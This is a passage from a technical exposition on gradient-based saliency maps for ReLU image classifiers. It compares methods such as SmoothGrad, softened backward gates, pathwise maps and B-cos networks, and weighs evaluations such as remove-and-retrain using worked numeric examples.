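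Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the gradients of trained networks have recognisable structure because the exponential of a class score acts as an unnormalized probability density for images of that class. The gradient then points towards images that the network treats as more typical of the class. In their experiments, bringing this density closer to the distribution of real images made the gradients more structured, and moving it away made them less structured. If they are right, a readable gradient may show what a class looks like more than what separates it from other classes.

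### Moving the zero of the pixel scale

Gradient×Input has a different weakness, which concerns how a file represents an image. One program may store black as 0 and white as 1, while another stores them as −1 and 0. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, show that the first layer's biases can absorb any such shift. If every image x becomes x + m, we replace each bias b in that layer with b − w·m, and the weighted sum stays the same:

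w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

All later layers receive the same values as before, so the scores and the activation pattern do not change.

Suppose we subtract 1 from both pixels in the three-unit example. The weights of h₁ and h₃ sum to zero, so these units need no correction, but h₂ needs a bias of 2.

| | Original scale | Shifted scale |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Score A | 1 | 1 |
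| Grad for A | (−1, 3) | (−1, 3) |
| Gradient×Input for A | (−2, 3) | (−1, 0) |
| Bias remainder | 0 | 2 |

Both decompositions add up to the score, but the second pixel contributes 3 on one scale and 0 on the other, even though the picture is the same and the network treats it the same way.

Kindermans and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a network that had 1,024 ReLUs per layer and reached 98.3 per cent accuracy on both scales. The Grad maps were identical, but the Gradient×Input maps differed. Gradient×Input is zero wherever the input is zero, and the shift moved those zeros from the black background to the white strokes of the digit. They also designed a shift to make a hand-drawn cat appear in the Gradient×Input map of a digit.

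Guided Backpropagation also passes this test, because it uses only the weights and the backward signals. The result is therefore a reason to avoid multiplying by the input without examining the effect, rather than a reason to prefer Grad in particular. It also shows a drawback of score exactness, since each pixel's share of the score depends on which brightness is set to zero.

A baseline helps if it shifts with the image, because x − x′ stays the same when m is added to both. Kindermans and colleagues found that a uniform shift did not affect Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. With a checkered shift, the uniform black image no longer corresponded to the old baseline, and the checkered pattern appeared in the map. Removing the baseline is not an easy solution either, because Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that completeness without a baseline contradicts the usual requirements.

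### How far the exactness reaches

Small-change accuracy is where the linear map should do best, because its predictions are exact until a unit switches. The distance from an image to the nearest switch is the smallest value, over all hidden units j, of

|zⱼ| / ‖∂zⱼ/∂x‖

The numerator is how far the unit's weighted sum is from zero, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which changing the image can change that sum. At (2, 1) in the three-unit network, the weighted sums of h₁ and h₃ are 1 and −1, and their gradients both have length 1.41. Any change to the input shorter than 0.71 therefore leaves the map exact.

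For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, VGG-16 has about 13.5 million ReLUs, and some of them will almost certainly be extremely close to switching. A change to the image that a person could see will switch many ReLUs. Each switch affects only some of the paths through the network, so the linear map can still be useful. Its usefulness depends more on how quickly the gradient changes as the switches accumulate.

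Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, worked this out for networks with random initial weights. The gradient is the sum of the weight products along all paths whose units are on. They assume that half the units in every layer are on for any one input, and a quarter are on for both of two inputs. With L layers, a fraction 1/2ᴸ of the paths is active for one input and 1/4ᴸ is active for both. Different paths have uncorrelated weights, so only the shared paths make the two gradients similar, and their correlation is

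(1/4ᴸ) / (1/2ᴸ) = 1/2ᴸ

For 16 layers, the correlation is about 0.000015. Skip connections slow the decay, and with batch normalization the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. For a 100-layer network of this kind, the theory predicts a correlation between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on how much the network scales down each layer's output.

Balduzzi and colleagues also plotted the gradients of networks that take a single number as input, at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from point to point, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, so its value at one point didn't help predict its value at the next, less than 0.02 away.

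These results support Smilkov and colleagues' suspicion that the noise in a gradient map comes from rapid fluctuation in the gradient, but they do not establish it for trained classifiers. The theorem describes typical pairs of inputs. For photographs, such a pair could be a cat and a lorry, which nobody expects to have the same gradient. The plotted networks are more relevant because neighbouring inputs are nearly the same, but they do not process images. All the analysis is of untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering.

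### The normal to the nearest decision boundary

One way to explain a classification is to ask which change to the image would alter it. In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) start from a linear classifier with two classes. Its decision boundary is flat, and they argue that only the vector perpendicular to the boundary, called its normal, faithfully explains the classification. A ReLU network's boundary consists of many flat pieces, so they propose using the normal of the piece nearest to the image.

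In the three-unit network, A and B are equal on the line x₁ = x₂, whose normal points along (1, −1). The gradient of B − A at (2, 1) is (1.5, −1.5), which has the same direction, while the gradient of B alone is (0.5, 1.5), which does not. The normal to the boundary between two classes depends on the difference of their scores, so the boundary view and the softmax argument lead to the same remedy, which is to explain that difference.

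Grad gives the right normal if the image and the nearest boundary point lie in the same linear region and the network has a single output whose sign decides the class. Otherwise it may be perpendicular only to the extension of a piece that ends before it gets there. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta bound the error for gradients that change slowly. Let g(x) be the gradient at the image, x′ the nearest boundary point and n the normal there. If, everywhere within a radius that includes x′, the gradient differs from g(x) by at most λ times the distance from x, then

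‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖

The approximation is good when the boundary is close or the gradient is stable. When gradients are shattered, λ is large and the bound is of little use.

Attacks on classifiers give indirect evidence that Grad often doesn't point toward the nearest boundary. An attacker can change an image in a single step along the sign of the gradient, or in many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta point out that the many-step attack is usually more effective. Recomputing the gradient wouldn't help if the gradient at the original image pointed directly at the boundary.

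They also measured the change directly on a pretrained ResNet-50. Finding the exact nearest boundary is intractable, so they ran several attacks and kept the closest altered image that got a different label. On ImageNet, the gradients at the two points were 8.48 apart for the ordinary network and 0.41 apart for a network trained to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10, the distances were 59.9 and 1.23. These distances are hard to interpret because they aren't adjusted for gradient length. A network with smaller gradients would have a smaller distance even if their direction changed just as much.

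For the ordinary network, 47 per cent of the attribution on 1,500 ImageNet photographs fell inside the box around the object, both for Grad and for the gradient at the boundary. SmoothGrad reached 55 per cent. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta conclude that a single piece of the boundary is not enough, and they propose Integrated Gradients with the nearest boundary point as the baseline, which reached 54 per cent. The box is a poor test of faithfulness, however, because a network may rely on the background. In an ordinary classifier, the nearest boundary can also be an imperceptible change away from the image, as with the panda that became a busby. The boundary's normal then explains how to fool the network better than it explains why the network recognised a panda.

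### Removing pixels and retraining

Removing a pixel is a much larger change than the exact map allows for. If no unit switches, setting pixel i to a value c changes the score by wᵢ(c − xᵢ). At (2, 1), setting the second pixel to 0 lowers B by the predicted 1.5. Setting the first pixel to 0 should lower B by 1 but lowers it by only 0.5, because h₁ turns off and h₃ turns on. Ranking pixels for removal by gradient size also doesn't follow this formula, because it leaves out how far each pixel is from c.

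Even so, many people read a large gradient as a sign of importance. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced a way to test such importance rankings, called remove and retrain (ROAR), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image by estimated importance, replaced the top-ranked share with the average colour value, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. Lower accuracy in the new networks means a better ranking, as in the test of RectGrad on CIFAR-10.

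When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the drop therefore came from the images being unlike those the original network was trained on.

The table shows the accuracy in per cent after removing the top-ranked 90 per cent, averaged over five training runs. Birdsnap contains photographs of birds, and Food 101 contains photographs of dishes.

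| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Grad | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |

Grad did worse than a random ranking on all three datasets, including at the lower levels of removal. This poor result depends on how Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels. They used the signed gradient, so pixels with strongly negative values counted as the least important. So when they removed the top 90 per cent, they retrained the network on only the pixels with the most negative gradients.

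A companion experiment by Hooker and colleagues, which kept the top-ranked 10 per cent of pixels and removed the rest, shows that these pixels are useful. On Birdsnap, accuracy was 57.51 per cent with the tenth that Grad ranked highest, 56.08 per cent with the tenth it ranked lowest, and about 38 per cent with a random tenth. Both ends of the ranking were informative, so the gradient's magnitude mattered much more than its sign. The positions of the chosen pixels might also have helped the new network, because they came from a trained classifier and could reveal the class.

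Squaring the gradients before ranking removes the sign. Hooker and colleagues report that Grad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation then did slightly better than random. A fairer reading of ROAR for the plain gradient is that its magnitude at a single image has only a little removal accuracy. The large gain came from averaging squared gradients over 15 noisy copies of the image. Averaging the signed gradients, as ordinary SmoothGrad does, made the result worse.

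Part of that large gain may come from the test itself. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR has a persistent bias related to the blurriness of maps. Averaged squares tend to form compact patches, and Hooker and colleagues observed that this ranking removed whole objects, whereas the others removed scattered pixels. A network can often fill in scattered gaps from the neighbouring pixels, but it cannot reconstruct a missing object. The low accuracy therefore partly reflects the shape of the removed area, and a ranking can do badly because nearby pixels still contain the information it removes.

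The retrained network may learn to use clues that the original network, which produced the map, ignored. ROAR measures whether the removed pixels contained information about the class that the remaining pixels could not replace, which is related to, but different from, whether the original network used them.

### Large gradients where there is no signal

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the magnitude directly. Their variant, DiffROAR, keeps either the k per cent of pixels with the largest gradients or the k per cent with the smallest, sets the rest to zero, and retrains a network on each version. The score is the difference between the two accuracies:

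DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k per cent − accuracy with the bottom k per cent

A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the pixels with small gradients were more useful.

The results varied with the network and the data. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, a fully connected network had positive scores at every level below 100 per cent. On Fashion-MNIST, the same kind of network did no better than random at most levels. A ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of ImageNet had negative scores whenever k was below 40 per cent, which means that a classifier learned more from the pixels Grad ranked lowest than from those it ranked highest.

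This result is less favourable to Grad than ROAR's result for the squared ranking. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because ROAR compares the ranking with a random one, while DiffROAR compares the top of the ranking with the bottom. The tests also used different datasets and replaced the removed pixels with different values. Shah and colleagues say that no test of this kind can be conclusive on real photographs, since nobody knows which features the network has learned.

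They therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which the relevant part of each image is known. Each image consists of two squares, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains the same pattern of lines in every image. Their networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking out the line pattern almost never changed a prediction.

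The gradients of an ordinary fully connected network and an ordinary ResNet-18 still highlighted both squares. This is the clearest failure of removal accuracy for Grad because it does not depend on retraining. The same trained network is unaffected when an area that its gradient marks as important is removed.

Shah and colleagues attribute the failure to "feature leakage", in which the gradient highlights places where the signal appears in other images of the dataset. In a control experiment where the digit was always on top, the gradients highlighted the digit and left the line pattern dark, as this explanation predicts.

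A simplified version of the dataset makes the mechanism easy to follow. An image has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is +1 or −1 and gives the class, and all the others are zero. The sum of the first five numbers classifies every image correctly:

S = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

If the signal is in third place, the gradient is still 1 for all five numbers and 0 for the other five. It shows which places can matter, but not which one matters in this image. A nonlinear network could give the third number a larger weight when the signal is there, but in experiments by Shah and colleagues, a ReLU network with 10,000 hidden units weighted all five equally. They also prove that, for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and a small amount of noise in the data, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient has the same size in every relevant block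 and is zero in the rest.

The gradient describes the function correctly here. A small change to any of the five numbers would change the score, because the network responds to a signal in any of those places. Gradient×Input is 1 for the third number and 0 for the others, which is probably the answer a user wants. It gives this answer only because the empty places contain zeros. In BlockMNIST the irrelevant square contains white lines, so Gradient×Input may be nonzero there.

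A ReLU network can also avoid this leakage. When Shah and colleagues trained the same architecture to withstand small adversarial changes to the ten numbers, its gradient clearly highlighted the number that carried the signal.

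## Whether a cleaner map of the same network is less faithful

Retraining produces a different network, so it does not help someone who must explain a classifier already in use. For a fixed network, one can only change the map. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that smoothing the map inherently makes it less faithful, because methods such as SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM explain a smoother substitute for the network.

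### A testable version of the claim

The claim is that, for a fixed network, any change that makes the map more readable also makes it less faithful. To test this, we have to specify which kind of faithfulness is meant.

A map that looks cleaner than the gradient predicts the effects of small input changes less accurately, but the reason is trivial. Inside a linear region, only the gradient correctly predicts the effect of every small change, so any other map is less accurate, even one that looks noisier.

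The claim that a cleaner map is less faithful is false if faithfulness means score exactness. Multiplying the photograph x by S(x)/‖x‖² gives a map whose products with the input sum exactly to the score. At (2, 1) in the three-unit network, this map for score A is (0.4, 0.2), and the products sum to 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. The map is as readable as the photograph, but the only information it contains about the network is the score.

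Parameter dependence and removal accuracy have to be settled by experiment. Two theoretical papers instead define faithfulness as closeness to the original gradient. Mehrpanah and colleagues split a map into coarse and fine spatial patterns with a Fourier transform and compute its expected frequency,

EF = ∫ ω · P(ω) dω

where P(ω) is the power of the map at spatial frequency ω. Scattered pixels give a high value and smooth patches a low one. Their "explanation gap" is the difference in expected frequency between the network's own gradient map and the map of the smoothed substitute. Removing fine detail lowers the expected frequency and widens the gap, so the trade-off follows from the definitions. The gap also ignores position. If we mirrored a gradient map from left to right, the gap would be zero, although the map would now mark the wrong pixels.

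*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) uses a stricter measure, the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps, and derives an upper bound on it that grows with the amount of noise used for smoothing. This measure does depend on position, but using it also assumes that the unsmoothed gradient is correct, and whether that assumption is justified depends on why the gradient is noisy.

### Two accounts of the noise

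According to Mehrpanah and colleagues, the noise in a gradient map reflects how the network behaves. ReLU networks respond sharply to fine detail, sometimes to individual pixels, and the gradient shows this. A cleaner map would then hide some of that sensitivity.

Smilkov and colleagues suspected instead that the noise comes from "essentially meaningless local variations" in the derivative. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) likewise considers the gradient at one point less meaningful than the average gradient over neighbouring points. On this account, the gradient is a poor summary of how the network behaves around the image, and a cleaner map could be a better one.

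A function from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) shows how the second account could be right. The function has two inputs, a and b. It changes only with the larger input in some strips of the plane and only with the smaller one in the strips between them, and its value stays within 0.5 of the average of a and b. At (20, 11.9) the value is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), so b seems irrelevant, but raising b to 15.9 raises the value to 18. The gradient averaged over a very large neighbourhood is close to (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts a rise of 2.

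The ranking reverses for a tiny change. The gradient correctly predicts that raising b by 0.05 leaves the value at 16, while the averaged gradient predicts a rise of 0.025. The function is piecewise linear, so a ReLU network can compute it over any bounded range. In such a network, the cleaner map is less faithful for small changes and more faithful for large ones.

Satkiewicz (2025), in *Tapping into the Black Box*, gives a reason to expect this kind of noise in trained networks. The score is continuous, so on the border between two linear regions both gradients must give the same score. In a network without biases, the difference between them must therefore be perpendicular to the image. In the three-unit network, the gradients of A on the two sides of (1.5, 1.5) are (−1, 3) and (0, 2). Their difference is (−1, 1), and its product with the input is zero. Satkiewicz argues that ordinary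 training does little to keep the parts of the gradients perpendicular to the image consistent, because they hardly affect the image's score. But they do affect the scores of neighbouring images, so they matter to anyone interested in how the score changes.

Mehrpanah and colleagues tested their account by training networks that differed only in how sharply the ReLU bends at zero. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet at two resolutions, sharper bends gave gradient maps with higher expected frequency. The ReLU's sharp bend therefore causes some of the noise. But smoothing the bend would also remove noise from a function like the one above, whose slope is erratic while its values are not, so the result fits both accounts.

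Adversarial examples are more informative because they show that at least some of the irregularity in ordinary classifiers is real. When an imperceptible change to an image of a panda makes the classifier label it a busby, the score itself has changed sharply, which meaningless slopes cannot explain. But gradients also shatter in untrained networks, which suggests that some of the irregularity is an accident of exactly where the derivative is taken.

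### What SmoothGrad describes exactly

SmoothGrad leaves the forward pass unchanged and averages the network's linear maps at noisy copies of the image. With enough copies, the average approaches the gradient of a different function:

S_σ(x) = average of S(x + g) over Gaussian noise g with standard deviation σ

∂S_σ(x)/∂x = average of Grad(x + g)

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves this equality. SmoothGrad is thus the exact gradient of the smoothed score S_σ, not of S.

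In the three-unit network, noise with σ = 0.71 adds variation with a standard deviation of 1 to each unit's weighted sum. At (2, 1) the sums are 1, 3 and −1, so h₁ is on for 84 per cent of the copies, h₂ for nearly all and h₃ for 16 per cent. The map for A is

−2 · 0.84 · (1, −1) + 1.00 · (1, 1) + 0.16 · (−1, 1) ≈ (−0.84, 2.84)

The network's gradient there is (−1, 3). Multiplying the averaged map by the input and summing gives 1.15, while the network's score is 1 and the smoothed score is 0.92. The averaged map is therefore not score-exact, even for the smoothed function.

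Averaging makes the map more stable near borders. At (1.51, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.51), the gradient of A jumps from (−1, 3) to (0, 2), but SmoothGrad gives about (−0.5, 2.5) at both. For two nearly identical images with nearly identical scores, most people would prefer the SmoothGrad maps, but neither of those maps correctly predicts the effect of a tiny change to the input.

The noisy copies of a photograph are only loosely "nearby". Noise of 15 per cent of the pixel range moves a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels by about 0.15 · √150,528 ≈ 58, while the distance from an all-black to an all-white image is 388. The length of such noise hardly varies, so almost every copy lies about 58 from the photograph. Whether the smoothed function still resembles the classifier therefore depends on how robust the classifier is to noise.

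The equality also requires signed gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that averaging absolute values does not give the gradient of any smoothed model. If a pixel's gradient is +1 in half the copies and −1 in the rest, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 1. Squaring the gradients has a similar effect, because

average of g² = (average of g)² + variance of g

where g now stands for one pixel's gradient. The version that did so well when Hooker and colleagues removed pixels and retrained the network was the squared one. Part of what it measures is how much the gradient fluctuates around the image, which the smoothed function's gradient leaves out.

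SmoothGrad still depends on the network's parameters, because every map in the average consists of products of weights. In the randomization tests, SmoothGrad maps changed nearly as much as Grad maps.

### Softening the gates on the way back

Satkiewicz also leaves the forward pass unchanged but replaces the gradient's on-off gate at each ReLU with a gradual one. In the revised version of the paper, *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, the rule for a backward signal R at a unit with weighted sum z is

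passed down: Φ(z/τ) · R

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below t, and the temperature τ sets how gradual the gate is. At the recommended τ = 0.6, a unit passes on more than 99.9 per cent of its signal when z = 2, 57 per cent when z = 0.1, 43 per cent when z = −0.1, and almost nothing when z = −2. Max pooling gets similar treatment, so positions with values close to the maximum also receive a share of the signal.

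As τ approaches zero, the rule reduces to the gradient's. As τ grows without limit, every gate approaches one half, and in a network without pooling the map approaches a multiple of the product of all the weight matrices. That product is the same for every image, so a map with too much softening would no longer explain the network's output for a particular image.

Averaging over nearby inputs justifies the rule. If small changes to the image add normal noise with standard deviation τ to a unit's weighted sum, the unit is on with probability Φ(z/τ), which is the average value of its gate. In the three-unit network with τ = 1, the softened gates are 0.84, 1.00 and 0.16, so one backward pass gives exactly the SmoothGrad map calculated above.

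With more than one hidden layer, the two maps can differ. Averaging the linear maps means averaging products of gates, while the softened rule multiplies average gates. These agree only if gates in different layers vary independently. For example, take a chain of two units, h = max(0, x) and k = max(0, h), at x = 0. Half of the nearby inputs switch both units on and half switch both off, so the average gradient is 0.5. Each softened gate is 0.5, so their product is 0.25. Using a single temperature τ also means assuming that every unit's sum varies equally, and Satkiewicz notes that τ should ideally differ between units.

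Satkiewicz compared the maps on 1,000 ImageNet images. The results for VGG-11 include several temperatures:

| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity correlation | Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad | 100.1 | 0.457 | 0.316 | 0.898 |
| Integrated Gradients | 75.8 | 0.434 | 0.379 | 0.752 |
| SmoothGrad | 52.0 | 0.513 | 0.385 | 0.781 |
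| Softened gates, τ = 0.3 | 38.2 | 0.578 | 0.401 | 0.245 |
| Softened gates, τ = 0.6 | 16.3 | 0.606 | 0.375 | 0.212 |
| Softened gates, τ = 1 | 14.6 | 0.577 | 0.323 | 0.203 |

Satkiewicz measured infidelity, the prediction error that Kokhlikyan and colleagues also used, by replacing square patches with random values and multiplying each map by the constant that minimizes its error. Faithfulness correlation compares the total attribution in a patch, ignoring signs, with the drop in score when the patch turns grey. Monotonicity correlation tests whether the score varies more for higher-ranked groups of pixels when the groups are perturbed in order of rank. Maximum sensitivity is the largest relative change in the map when the image changes slightly, so it measures stability rather than faithfulness.

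For large changes to the image, these figures contradict the claim of a general trade-off. The softened maps look much clearer than Grad and also better predict the effect of replacing patches. SmoothGrad also beats Grad on all four measures, and this result does not come from its developers, since the method was included only as a competitor. The figures do not measure accuracy for small changes, which the softened rule loses wherever it changes the direction of the gradient.

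Softening further, from τ = 0.6 to τ = 1, lowers both correlations. Softening the pooling layers of VGG-11 by raising their temperature from 0.01 to 0.5 improves maximum sensitivity from 0.555 to 0.208 but worsens infidelity from 9.1 to 24.1.

One baseline suggests that readability and accuracy for large changes are partly separate. Satkiewicz followed the plain gradient uphill for five steps, recomputing it each time, and used the total change to the image as the map. This map's infidelity on VGG-11 was 18.5, close to the softened map's 16.3, but its features were barely discernible. Computing the gradient at several points therefore corrects much of its error without producing a clean picture.

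Satkiewicz compared four gradient methods with softened versions of themselves on three networks, including a vision transformer, using five measures. The softened version was clearly better in 46 of the 60 comparisons and clearly worse in 7. Its advantage was smaller on the three measures of faithfulness than on the other two, which concern stability and localisation. On faithfulness, it was clearly better in 23 of 36 comparisons, including all 12 for infidelity. The other two faithfulness measures are correlations, and softening no longer improved either of them on ResNet-50 once the maps had been averaged over noisy copies of the image. This would be expected if softening and averaging have much the same effect. Softening is much faster, though, taking 0.1 seconds for ten images on ResNet-50 compared with 2.6 seconds for SmoothGrad.

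The evaluation includes no parameter randomization test. The closest measure, reported as an absolute correlation, compares the maps for the correct class and a random other class. On VGG-11 it averages 0.064 for softened gates and 0.053 for Grad, with standard deviations of 0.33 and 0.29. Values between 0 and 1 with such small averages cannot vary that much, so the averages must come from signed correlations. Positive and negative correlations cancel when averaged, so the small averages do not show that the maps are almost independent.

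The standard deviations are more informative because they give the typical size of a correlation. On ResNet-50, the standard deviation rises from 0.26 at τ = 0.3 to 0.42 at τ = 0.6 and 0.45 at τ = 1. Softening thus makes the maps for different classes more closely related, although they remain far from identical.

Satkiewicz also hypothesizes, more boldly, that the softened map approximates the gradient of a simpler model that the network learns early in training and that largely determines its decisions. If so, the clean map would be more faithful to the decision than the gradient is. The evidence so far is the quality of the maps and the scores above, and Satkiewicz leaves a systematic study of the training process to later work.

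### Linear models from part of the network

Another way to get a cleaner map is to leave out some active units. The implicit linear map is a sum over all chains of active units from the pixels to the score. In *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) choose a connected subset of hidden units, which they call a path, and add up only the chains that run through it.

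Their own example is a network with two inputs:

h₁ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 4)

S = max(0, h₁ − h₂ + 2) − 1

The network predicts the positive class when the score is positive. At (1, 4) the hidden units output 3 and 1, and the score is 3. The gradient is (−2, 0), because x₂ raises both hidden units equally and their effects on the score cancel. Lim and colleagues call this a mixed message, since h₁ raises the score and h₂ lowers it. Keeping only h₁ gives the weights (−1, 1), so x₂ now appears as evidence for the positive class.

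These weights are wrong for small changes. Raising x₂ from 4 to 4.1 leaves the score at 3, as the gradient predicts. The weights are better at predicting the effect of removing an input. Setting x₂ to 0 lowers the score from 3 to 1, although the exact map gives x₂ no contribution. Multiplied by the input, the path's weights become (−1, 4), which overstates the drop but correctly identifies x₂ as the input whose removal lowers the score.

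In a deep network, an algorithm chooses the units from the top layer down. It multiplies each unit's activation by its weight for every class and applies a softmax over the classes. It then keeps units whose share for the target class is above average, up to a limit set by the user. The user also sets how many layers to cover, and the algorithm uses the ordinary gradient below them. The final map is the resulting weights multiplied by the input, so it also shows the outlines of the photograph.

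Lim and colleagues tested the maps by deletion, the usual removal test, and by insertion, which adds pixels to an empty image in order of rank. A good ranking raises the class output quickly during insertion. Each cell gives the insertion score (higher is better), then the deletion score (lower is better).

| Map | VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | ResNet-18, ten ImageNet classes | Small network, CIFAR-10 |
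|---|---|---|---|
| Grad | 0.822 / 0.255 | 0.580 / 0.210 | 0.518 / 0.198 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.883 / 0.215 | 0.689 / 0.180 | 0.742 / 0.142 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.926 / 0.176 | 0.713 / 0.172 | 0.790 / 0.148 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.920 / 0.275 | 0.732 / 0.225 | 0.677 / 0.386 |
| Pathwise | 0.936 / 0.179 | 0.805 / 0.179 | 0.833 / 0.239 |

The pathwise maps had the best insertion score every time but never the best deletion score, and on CIFAR-10 they did worse than Grad at deletion. Leaving out some of the active units that Gradient×Input uses improved five of the six scores, though the deletion score on ResNet-18 improved by only 0.001. Lim and colleagues also tried many combinations of layers and units, whereas Grad and Gradient×Input have nothing to tune.

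In some of Lim and colleagues' examples, partial maps show what a full map cannot. For one photograph of a fox, one path highlighted the eyes and another the ears. When the network mistook a mantis for a prison, the path for "prison" highlighted a background that resembled bars. They also found that the algorithm tends to choose the same units for images of one class and different units for other classes, even for huskies and red foxes. The selection therefore depends on the class, but they did not randomize the weights.

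### What separates these methods from Guided Backpropagation

Guided Backpropagation also changes only the backward pass, and it too produces clean maps, largely by reconstructing the input image. Changing only the backward pass therefore doesn't make a map unfaithful, but it doesn't guarantee that the map is faithful either. Faithfulness depends on which information the altered rule discards.

A softened gate depends only on the forward pass, so for a given image the backward pass is multiplication by one fixed matrix. The difference between the maps for two classes is therefore the map of the difference between their scores. At (2, 1) in the three-unit network with τ = 1, the softened maps are (−0.84, 2.84) for A and (0.42, 1.58) for B. Subtracting A's map from B's gives (1.26, −1.26), which points in the same direction as the gradient of B − A. Guided Backpropagation gives (1, 1) for both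 classes, so the difference between its maps is (0, 0).

The mechanism that Nie and colleagues found also does not apply. Softened gates keep signals of both signs, and in a random network with one hidden layer these signals average to zero, so no copy of the image builds up. The theorem of Sixt and colleagues does not force the maps to converge either, because it requires matrices without negative entries.

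Pathwise maps are closer to Guided Backpropagation. Both methods make the map cleaner by dropping evidence against the class. In the example from Lim and colleagues, Guided Backpropagation returns the same weights as the pathwise map, (−1, 1), because it blocks the negative signal at h₂, the unit that the path leaves out.

The two methods differ when a unit separates two classes. At (2, 1) in the three-unit network, the algorithm of Lim and colleagues compares the classes and selects h₁ for B, since h₁ lowers B less than it lowers A, whereas Guided Backpropagation discards h₁. But the path selected by Lim and colleagues' algorithm has the weights (−0.5, 0.5). Because these weights leave out the effect on A, the first pixel appears to count against B, although brightening it favours B over A.

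| Map | Score exactness | Small-change accuracy | Parameter dependence | Removal accuracy and similar tests | Who ran those tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, signed | lost | exact only for the smoothed function | kept | better than Grad on VGG-11 | others |
| Softened gates | lost | lost | untested with random weights | mostly better than Grad | its own author |
| Pathwise | kept only for the chosen part of the score | lost | untested with random weights | best at insertion, mixed at deletion | its own authors |
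| Guided Backpropagation | lost | lost | weak, especially for late layers | better than Grad in some tests, worse in others | others |

The last row is a reason for caution about the two above it, because Guided Backpropagation did well in Binder and colleagues' patch test even though it depends only weakly on the network's parameters. The algebra gives reasons to expect a better result for softened gates, but confirming it would still require randomizing the weights and comparing the maps.

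## Networks built or trained so that their linear map can be read

Researchers have tried to make a network's exact linear map readable by changing the network rather than cleaning up the map. They have built networks from a different kind of unit, and they have trained ordinary networks to withstand small changes to the image that are designed to fool them.

### A unit that rewards alignment

An ordinary unit computes the dot product of its weights w and its input x, which equals ‖w‖ · ‖x‖ · cos(x, w). The cosine is 1 when w and x point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. A large ‖w‖ can make up for a small cosine, so a large response doesn't mean that the weights resemble the input.

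Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, designed a unit for which it does. The unit scales its weights to length 1, written ŵ, and multiplies the response by a power of the cosine:

B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ·x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|ᴮ⁻¹

The designer chooses B, and the unit is linear when B = 1. For any B, the output is at most ‖x‖, and it equals ‖x‖ only when the weights point exactly along the input. A larger B further shrinks the output when the weights are poorly aligned with the input.

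For example, let B = 2 and let the input be (3, 4), which has length 5:

| Weights ŵ | Cosine | Linear response | B-cos output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 4.8 | 4.61 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Doubling the weights from (1, 0) to (2, 0) would make an ordinary unit output 6, more than the perfectly aligned unit in the last row. The B-cos unit would still output 1.8.

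Böhle, Fritz and Schiele train the network with a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so the network has to produce a large score for the correct class. Because each unit's output has an upper limit, the network reaches its maximum only if every unit's weights align with its input. Training to raise the scores therefore turns the weights towards patterns that images of the class share.

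A ReLU network is under no such pressure, although its scores take the same form, W(x)x plus a bias remainder. Its weights only have to separate the classes, and weights that do this well may look nothing like the object. Suppose one pixel contains a signal plus the brightness of the background, and another contains only the background. The weights (1, −1) recover the signal perfectly, but the background pixel's weight is equal in size to that of the pixel with the signal. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) cites such distractors as the reason the weights of linear and piecewise linear classifiers need not align with the relevant signal.

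### One matrix, but not the gradient

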